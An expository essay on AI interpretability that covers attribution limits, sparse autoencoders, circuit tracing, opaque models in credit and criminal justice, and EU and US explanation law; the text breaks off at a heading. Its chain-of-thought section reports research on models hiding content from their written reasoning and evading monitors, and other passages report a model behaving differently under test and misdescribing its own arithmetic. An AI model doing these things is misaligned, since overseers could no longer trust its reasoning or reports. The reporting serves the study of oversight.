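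Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt. The reference applicant earns $60,000 and owes $5,000, while the rejected applicant earns $20,000 and owes $30,000. SHAP needs the model's output for four combinations:

| Income | Debt | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $5,000 | 0.10 |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 0.20 |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | 0.30 |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | 0.80 |

- If income changes first, it adds 0.10 and debt then adds 0.60.
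- If debt changes first, it adds 0.20 and income then adds 0.50.
- On average, income adds (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30 and debt adds (0.60 + 0.20)/2 = 0.40.

The two credits add up to 0.70, the difference between the two applicants' scores. Low income alone adds 0.10 and high debt alone adds 0.20. The remaining 0.40 comes from the combination, but SHAP splits it evenly between income and debt, so the credits don't show that the combination accounts for more than half of the difference.

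The applicant can't tell from the SHAP credits whether earning a little more would help, because the calculation never used an income between $20,000 and $60,000. Two models could match all four rows of the table, and so have identical SHAP credits, but give different scores at $25,000. If one gave 0.75 and the other 0.85, a small rise in income would help under the first model and hurt under the second.

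Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in 2024. Their result covers every attribution method, including SHAP, that is complete (the credits add up to the difference from the reference) and linear (the credits for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate credits). For flexible enough classes of models, including neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to a small change in an input. The same holds for some other common questions, such as whether a model relies on an irrelevant input.

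The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads people about trained networks. But it means nobody can safely infer "a higher income would have helped" from the credits alone, which matters if a law accepts them as the reasons for a refusal. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model again with the inputs changed, so the bank could enter $25,000 and look at the score.

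Attribution methods also have problems outside the theorem. In their November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues report that different methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods barely respond to changes in the model's weights, so they can't be describing what it learned. Even a correct score shows only that an input mattered. To find out how the network used that input, researchers have to look at the hidden layers.

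### Separating features that share neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition by separating the features that share neurons. It takes in the activity of one layer, rewrites it as a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original activity from the list. In the standard version, training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × sum of the feature values

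In the earlier example, two neurons stored "dog" as (1, 0), "car" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "tree" as (−0.5, −0.87). An autoencoder that has learned these three directions could rebuild (1, 0) either from one unit of "dog" or from two units of "dog" plus one each of "car" and "tree", because "car" and "tree" add up to (−1, 0), which cancels one unit of "dog". The penalty is λ for the first combination and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. The autoencoder learns the directions from many examples, and a person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

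Researchers have extracted millions of features from large language models this way, and many seem to have clear meanings. But a feature may not activate in every case its name suggests. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a separate feature covers that word instead. Anyone using the first feature to detect words starting with S would miss some without knowing it. In larger autoencoders, one feature may also split into several. Splitting a "bank" feature into one for investment banks and another for river banks is helpful, but other splits are less useful.

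The features also depend on chance. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same activity, differing only in their random starting weights, often share fewer than half of their features. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% matched for one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. There can be several accurate ways to break up the same activity, so the unmatched features aren't necessarily false. But the mismatch is a reason to doubt that any particular list shows the units that the network itself uses.

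Comparisons with random baselines raise a more basic doubt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained models, so their apparent meanings must have come largely from patterns in the text.

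In a 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Tutubalina and colleagues used a different baseline, autoencoders with some parts left random instead of trained. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when used to edit the model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, trained autoencoders reconstructed 71% of the variation but found only 9% of the true features. Accurate reconstruction and interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

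In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether the features were useful in practice. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages from a model's hidden activity. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activity fitted to labelled examples, was nearly perfect even on kinds of messages missing from those examples. Detectors built from autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar messages. The team then lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

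This result is evidence about usefulness more than about understanding. The team already knew which concept it wanted to detect, but autoencoders are mainly meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A probe also explains little. It shows that information is present, but Madsen and colleagues point out that this does not show the model uses it. Still, if the features were the model's real building blocks, detectors based on them should have worked better on new messages.

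### Tracing one answer through the network

Attribution graphs are meant to show how one feature leads to another, which a list of features does not. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the method in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's layers of ordinary neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, the replacement uses a few active features at a time, but it learns to predict the layers' output instead of reconstructing its own input. For a single prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's value multiplied by a weight. If a feature has a value of 2 and each unit adds 0.6 to a later feature, the connection between them has a strength of 1.2. The graph shows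 the strongest connections from the prompt to the predicted word, along with error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital. The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the graph correctly predicted how a change would affect the original model.

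Another graph showed how Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, which involves carrying the one, rather than the two paths in the graph.

Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these graphs show only part of the calculation. Analysing a short prompt could also take a few hours.

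Barez and colleagues describe similar limits across the field. A circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most methods explain the choice of a single token, so they don't extend easily to an answer of several paragraphs. Training the replacement features for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU hours. Like Drori's pruned circuits, the replacement may also produce the right output in a different way from the full model, so the graph could omit a harmful mechanism that is present in the model. Experiments like the Texas one reduce this risk for the features that researchers test, but not for those they never find.

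Even careful work on tiny networks can need revision. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained the algorithm that small networks learn for group operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. A second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that covered them. This was progress, but each of the first two explanations had seemed to fit the evidence available at the time.

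### When looking inside beats asking the model

Looking inside a model is worthwhile only if it reveals something that questioning the model would not. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 720 small language models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, following a hidden decision tree that used one to four of ten stated facts. They also trained a third of the models to give the true reason for each decision, and another third to give a false reason based on facts the tree ignored. The rest had no training in giving reasons.

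The language model GPT-5.1 read ten decisions by each model under study and proposed a rule to explain them. In some tests it also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool. A second language model then used the rule to predict 90 further decisions.

| Extra information | No reasons taught | True reasons taught | False reasons taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
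| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradient attribution measures how much a small change in an input would shift the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching is a more refined method of the same kind. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

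Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true. When they were false, the investigator did slightly worse than with the ten decisions alone, and relevance patching was the most helpful addition. An auditor usually doesn't know which kind of model they are dealing with, so relevance patching is the safer choice because it helped with all three kinds.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. Scores from the gradient methods depended mainly on whether the hidden tree used a fact. Scores from autoencoder features separated used facts from unused ones no better than chance, and scores from some other methods depended mostly on which fact was being scored. These weaker tools detected what the model represented but not how it decided. The success of gradients doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't apply to plain gradients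 because they need not add up to the output.

None of the tools came close to solving the problem. When the tree used four facts, every tool was between 57% and 61% accurate, not far above guessing. A coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator but gained only one or two points over relevance patching. Seeing more decisions helped, and the advantage of looking inside the network, about ten points with three decisions, shrank as the number grew.

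The test may be unfair to autoencoders and circuit tracing. Zhong and colleagues used ready-made tools for Gemma 2, the model they started from, so the tools had not been trained on the hidden rules. The prompt also labelled the facts clearly, which suits methods that score inputs. In a real audit, nobody may have listed the important fact. But the models were small and the rules short, so a failure here is discouraging for audits of much larger systems.

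### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so unlike an explanation requested afterwards, a chain of thought can be part of the calculation that produces the answer, as notes are when a person does long division. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this text can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

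A chain of thought can still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues note that a model may know an answer from memory and then write a justification that played no part in producing it. They cite evidence that explanations may be more faithful when a task requires reasoning, so a reader can learn most from a chain of thought when the model could not solve the problem without one.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the insight gained from reading a model's chain of thought may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Early evidence was reassuring, since OpenAI reported in March 2026 that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning showed, even when told to.

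By the end of the year the evidence was less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

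One measure is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports the institute's estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

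OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that became better at predicting text during pretraining, their initial training, also became better at reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, could make it better at controlling what it writes, as could training on text from other models. The March report had found that this control decreased with further training, so the effect seems to depend on how developers do that training. OpenAI's researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect written reasoning to become less informative as models become more capable.

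Some of the causes are easier to avoid than others. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes the problem to rewards that don't match what developers want. It also lists causes that other researchers have proposed, such as training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, or accidentally letting the reasoning affect the model's grade. Developers can correct these mistakes. But if a model reasons without writing out its steps because it has become better at predicting text, developers can't easily prevent that without giving up some of the ability that makes the model useful.

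### Young field or no short description?

The failures so far may be due more to the tools than to the networks, because the field is young and its standards are weak. Researchers have been able to extract features from large models only since about 2024, and Barez and colleagues describe the limits of present methods as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They also complain that papers often choose favourable examples, leave out simple baselines and use measures that can't be compared.

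Researchers who accept this still disagree about what to aim for. Those whom Barez and colleagues call ambitious want a full account of how a model works, because a partial one might miss a dangerous mechanism. Pragmatic researchers want whatever helps with a specific problem. For example, researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it seemed to be under test. They identified a direction in its hidden activity linked to this and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. They did this without fully explaining how the model recognised tests.

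The other reading is that capable models' calculations have no description short enough for people to understand. A model may use concepts that match no human word, and Barez and colleagues think that translating activity spread over many neurons into a human-level account inevitably loses information. Nobody knows how much is lost. The counting argument about short programs allows for networks without a short description, but it can't show that any particular network lacks one.

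The successes so far don't settle how far a network can be understood. Researchers could follow how a network finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but this isn't surprising because the task takes only two steps. Even with perfect tools, a complete account of how a network translates a novel might be as long as a dictionary. People may therefore understand many separate behaviours of a network without ever understanding the whole.

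Researchers could get better evidence by applying newer tools to the same model and prompts. If the share of prompts they could explain satisfactorily rose well above a quarter, much of the opacity that Anthropic met in 2025 would turn out to have come from researchers' ignorance. If the share stayed at about a quarter while the tools kept improving on small networks whose algorithms are already known, the second reading would become more likely. Most published comparisons change the model, the prompts and the standard of explanation at once, so they can't yet distinguish between the two readings.

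## Why do developers build opaque models?

Researchers would not have to work backwards from a finished network if its developers had made it readable from the start. Developers build opaque models partly because of habit and the market, and partly because of what it takes to make a model capable.

### Training that rewards only prediction

The loss in ordinary training has no term for readability, but developers can add one. For models made of if-then rules, Rudin gives the quantity to minimise as

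share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Suppose the penalty λ is 0.01 per rule, the best list of three rules gets 34% of cases wrong, and the best list of four gets 33.5% wrong. The totals are 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 for three rules and 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375 for four, so the program keeps the shorter list. It accepts a fourth rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

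Leaving out such a term is a design choice, though often not a deliberate one. Rudin told Quanta Magazine (2023) that nobody used to teach interpretability. The 2018 credit-scoring competition was also biased toward black boxes, since it asked entrants to explain them. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin recall in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019) that one team ignored the rules and entered a model that people could read.

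Training can penalize a model for being hard to read only if readability can be measured. A program can count the rules in a rule-based model, but there is no agreed measure of how readable a large language model is. The number of non-zero weights and the compressibility of the network's activity are rough substitutes. Developers therefore have more freedom to choose a readable model for tabular data than for language.

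### Scale and chips

Developers of language models have a stronger reason. Larger models predict better, and the improvement is easy to forecast. A company that has fitted a curve like Guide Labs' can estimate the benefit of a bigger model before paying for it.

The curve also allows a rough estimate of how much performance a company gives up for readability. OpenAI's weight-sparse models take at least 100 times more computation than dense ones. If Guide Labs' curve for ordinary left-to-right models held that far, using the same computation on a dense model would lower its loss by 1 − 100^(−0.06), or about 24%. A company that chose the sparse model would give up this improvement, while its competitors could still get it.

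Today's chips also favour dense networks, so developers build them, and chip makers then design the next chips for them. Different demand might have led to different chips, but if OpenAI's researchers are right about the wiring that scattered weights need, part of the disadvantage of using such weights is physical.

The opacity that comes with scale is therefore partly intrinsic and partly a choice. If a small model can't do a task well, the opacity of a larger one is intrinsic to doing that task well. Companies still choose how much capability to pursue, but they do so under competitive pressure. A company that accepts a weaker model on its own may lose its customers, but if the whole industry did the same, no company would be at a disadvantage.

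### The extra work of a readable model

Doboszewski and Elder rely on Rudin for the point that interpretable models take specialist work, and they offer no new measurements of that work. But time matters in the case they study, the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide group of radio telescopes that makes images of black holes. The telescope collects data faster than scientists can analyse it. Its 2018 observations of one black hole led to a published image only in 2024. A planned expansion would increase observing time from about a week a year to about three months.

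They conclude that astronomers can use opaque methods where other methods independently check the results. They also note that a biased image of a black hole is unlikely to seriously harm anyone, but they see good reasons to prefer interpretable models in criminal justice.

For tabular data, the extra computation is usually manageable. Angelino and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe CORELS, a program that finds a short list of rules and proves that no other list scores better. They timed it on records of police stops in New York, using it to predict whether the person stopped had a weapon.

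| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

Search time rises steeply as the lists get longer, but even the slowest search took less than half an hour. Human work is harder to reduce. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical points card by hand, adding and removing facts and rounding the numbers. Software can now make those adjustments in minutes, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide which facts are meaningful and what would make the model readable. Many organisations have no one with that training.

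The specialist work needed to build a model people can follow can pay for itself. Rudin presents a points card for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients, which gives one point for an earlier seizure and two for a certain pattern of brain activity. Hospitals use it to decide who needs long monitoring. By the researchers' own figures, it cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6% and saved more than $1,100 per patient. Where such a card is possible, a developer who avoids the expense of building one has made a design choice. But no one knows how to build a model that is as capable as a large language model and that people can follow throughout, however much specialist work goes into it.

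### One answer on a parole form

A company may also want to keep its formula secret in order to sell it. The best-known example is COMPAS, a set of risk scores made by Northpointe (now equivant). American courts and prisons use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), the lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who went to prison for his part, at 16, in an armed robbery in which a man died. Twenty-six years later he had trained service dogs, volunteered in a youth programme and gone a decade without breaking a prison rule. The parole board refused to release him in July 2016, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

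Rodríguez found that his evaluator had mistakenly ticked "yes" on question 19, which asks whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". The weights were secret, so he could not look up how much this mattered and instead compared his results with those of other prisoners. One had the same answers except for question 19. Another was reassessed after an evaluator changed that answer from "yes" to "no", and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on the ten-point scale.

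The staff member who had filled in the form agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody produced a new score. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the old score, and this time the board released him. The error may have kept him in prison about six months longer, but it is impossible to be sure, because the same score did not stop the second board from releasing him.

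*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) explains that experts designed COMPAS over years of sociological research. COMPAS is not a neural network, and no learning algorithm produced it. Its documentation describes a weighted sum of the person's age, their age at first arrest and several subscores. If that is accurate, a trained reader could follow the formula, and the obstacle to understanding it is that it is secret.

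### Three rules with the same accuracy

Angelino and colleagues, who include Rudin, tested whether the secret formula predicted better than a public one. They used records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether people would be arrested again within two years. Rudin prints one of the models that CORELS found:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
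- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

Over ten test portions of the data, such lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by almost two points between portions, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. Standard machine-learning methods, including random forests, did no better.

The comparison has limits. The researchers had to convert COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no, so they counted scores of 5 or more as predictions of arrest. The rule lists were also trained on data from people in the same county, while COMPAS was built for national use and may not have been. Finally, the lists matched COMPAS's score for reoffending, but the board that refused Rodríguez cited its score for prison misconduct, which nobody has shown three rules could replace.

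### The maker's reply

In 2018 another study found that a model with only two inputs, age and earlier convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* made three main objections. It said that the risk score uses six inputs, not 137, because most of the questionnaire is about what help a person needs. It also said that the researchers had probably tested their small model on the same sample they built it from, which would overstate its accuracy, and that equal accuracy confirms that COMPAS works.

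The second objection does not apply to the rule lists, which Angelino and colleagues tested on people left out of training, though not on people from another state. The third is correct, but it is not a reason for a court to pay for a secret formula when a free one predicts equally well.

The first objection affects how often mistakes are likely to matter. Using an illustrative error rate of 1% per answer, Rudin calculates that a form with 137 questions has a 1 − 0.99^137 ≈ 75% chance of containing at least one error. With six inputs, the chance would be only 6%. However, equivant may be counting subscores that each combine several answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, put the number of questions behind the violent-crime score at up to 26, which gives a chance of up to 23%. The rule list needs only three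 facts, which gives a 3% chance.

In that article, Rudin and colleagues also answer a later reply from two of the company's researchers, who pointed out that every agency using COMPAS can see its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues respond that the people it scores cannot. They add that the company was by then trying to patent the model, which would protect the formula while making it public.

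Secrecy had harmed the company too, because outsiders had to guess how COMPAS calculated its scores. The news organisation ProPublica had accused COMPAS of racial bias after assuming a particular relationship between age and the score. Rudin and colleagues found that the scores in Florida didn't follow the straight-line relationship with age that the company's own guide implied, and argue that ProPublica's conclusion about race was therefore unsound. The company called the equation in the guide informal.

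COMPAS is still in use despite the dispute. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* is a recent evaluation for a jail in New Mexico.

### Who profits and who pays for mistakes

Rudin and Radin argue, in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *Why Black Boxes in Smart Software?* (2020), that belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability has let companies sell black boxes for serious decisions when very simple models would do. Rudin had already argued that a company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if its model were just three rules that customers could copy onto a card. If a wrong prediction makes a prisoner serve extra time, the company loses nothing, so it has little reason to make the model simple or easy to check. Rudin compares this with the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

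Another of Rudin's examples is BreezoMeter, a private air-quality model that Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. It rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why. Buyers can also be misled about how well a secret model works. Rudin told the magazine Gulan about a model that seemed almost perfect at predicting whether an embryo would implant, but its test data turned out to include many easy cases.

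Companies have an incentive to keep their models secret, but that doesn't mean they need secrecy to survive. Washington Monthly compares two programs that match traces of DNA to suspects. The developer of TrueAllele said that releasing its code could put him out of business. Its main rival, STRmix, let defendants inspect its code under a confidentiality order and claimed 54% of the US market. STRmix's developer credited the company's success to training and customer support. In predictive policing, HunchLab published its inputs and used open-source code, while its competitor PredPol withheld details for years.

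Commercial secrecy is a choice, and competition doesn't always force it. Secrecy leads to opacity only indirectly. A company whose business is selling predictions has no reason to look for a model so simple that customers could make the predictions themselves.

### Readable to the customer, hidden from competitors

A company could avoid this conflict by using an interpretable model and explaining each decision while keeping the full model secret, but the explanations help competitors copy the model. A competitor could submit thousands of invented loan applications, collect the decisions and reasons, and train a close imitation.

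*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes giving explanations that are true but narrow. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It could give a 19-year-old applicant the reason "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The lender would refuse everyone who fits that description, but the explanation doesn't reveal that it would also refuse older people with the same income.

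The method starts with the rule that the applicant met and adds other facts about the applicant, up to a set length, so that the explanation covers as few people in the lender's records as possible. If 100 past applicants had incomes below $5,000 and eight of them were 20 or under, adding age to the explanation reveals the decision for eight people instead of 100. The researchers report that this protected models against three strategies for copying them. They aim only to slow copying, because someone who asks enough questions will eventually succeed.

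The researchers call such an explanation faithful because the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older without changing any decision. The lender could do that, but the applicant may wrongly conclude that turning 21 would help. The researchers would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but that doesn't tell the applicant that age is irrelevant.

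The proposal still weakens the commercial case for black boxes. It works with rules, decision trees and many of the additive models that lenders use, so a lender that wants to protect its formula does not have to choose a model its own staff can't understand.

### How much the largest developers disclose

Large language models are opaque, and their developers also keep many details secret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for how much they publish about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

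In 2025 IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The gap suggests that companies have a real choice about secrecy, although even a perfect score would not make a network interpretable. But IBM was not competing to build the most capable model, and the companies that were had more to lose by revealing their methods to rivals.

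## What explanations does the law require?

A company may owe an explanation to the people its model affects, even if it keeps the model secret or never made it readable. Lenders in the European Union and the United States have had such duties for years. The rules specify what a lender must tell an applicant, so the lender can lawfully use an opaque model only if it can supply that information truthfully. They don't limit the number of weights in a model or require a particular kind.

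### Automated decisions in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

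Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what a company does with their data. For automated decisions, this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither Article 15 nor Article 22, which covers automated decisions, mentions a right to an explanation. Only the preamble does, and because preambles are not binding on their own, lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR created such a right.

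The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide who must provide the information. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor rating. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its methods, but kept the weights secret and argued that the decision was the lender's. The lender generally wouldn't know how an agency had calculated a score. The Court closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 then fall on the agency and not just on the lender.

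### Why a formula is not enough

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because her creditworthiness was too low, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

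An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain, and another court in Vienna later had to work out what that meant in practice. It appointed an expert, who said that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into the calculation
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to supply other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the answer.

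The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court added that a company must explain even a complex calculation.

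This seems to rule out opaque models, but the Court then suggested an explanation that is much easier to provide. It said that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A bank can work this out by changing the inputs and running the model again, without understanding how the model reaches its result.

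It is unclear how far these two parts of the judgment are consistent. "You would have got the contract with a higher income" is accurate about the result but hardly describes the principles behind it. The Court left national courts to decide when such a statement is enough. A points card may avoid the problem, because the Court rejected complex formulas and a short card could be understood without further explanation.

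The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible but false explanation. The Court said Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the favourable one it had sent to CK. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to check the explanation herself, since otherwise a company could make one up. The Court of Justice confirmed her right to check her personal data, but did not require companies to give people enough information to test an explanation against the model.

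### How courts weigh trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that national law can't decide such cases in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority's staff have a duty of confidentiality. The authority or court may allow only partial disclosure, but the GDPR's preamble says that trade secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

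This procedure can deal with a secret formula like COMPAS's, because a judge or an expert can read the formula and decide what to pass on. It does little about opacity, because a judge who has all of a large network's weights still can't tell whether the company's explanation is true.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out many cases in which a person makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers such cases for "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists in an annex. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, as the German security company usd notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A person seriously affected by such a decision can require the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main points of the decision.

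Article 13 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The companies must also provide instructions that describe, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. A bank that builds its own network is both supplier and user. Article 13 doesn't require an inherently interpretable model, only a "sufficiently" transparent system. The technical standards that might define "sufficiently" more precisely are late.

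Partly because of that delay, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so that article has formally applied since August 2026. But it did postpone the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk, so a lender can argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027.

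The Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system already in service on that date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier may also keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. A bank that installs a network in November 2027 could therefore avoid both articles indefinitely, though this may depend on whether regular retraining counts as a significant change.

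The same regulation lists "a lack of transparency" among the "risks inherent to AI systems". This suggests that the EU's lawmakers see opacity as inherent to the technology, yet in Article 13 they treat it as something designers can reduce.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For many consumer loans, Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit may do so. The directive was due to apply from 20 November 2026. It entitles borrowers to a clear explanation from the lender and a review of the decision whenever automated processing played a part in assessing their creditworthiness.

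### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Act's Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender must state its main reasons specifically, so it cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

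The bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires each reason to accurately describe a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender must give every main reason, but the commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The American rule requires less in this respect than the Court of Justice does, because a list of factors does not show the direction or size of their effects.

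The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the main reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose that more points mean lower risk:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 18 | 25 |
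| Existing debt | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Years at address | 8 | 12 | 11 |

The applicant loses the most points on debt when compared with people who just passed (11, against 8 for income), but the most on income when compared with all applicants (15, against 12 for debt). Both answers are lawful, so even a model that anyone can read doesn't determine a single "main reason".

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on debt, so neither has a fixed number of points. The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity for a neural network.

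### The bureau's withdrawn guidance

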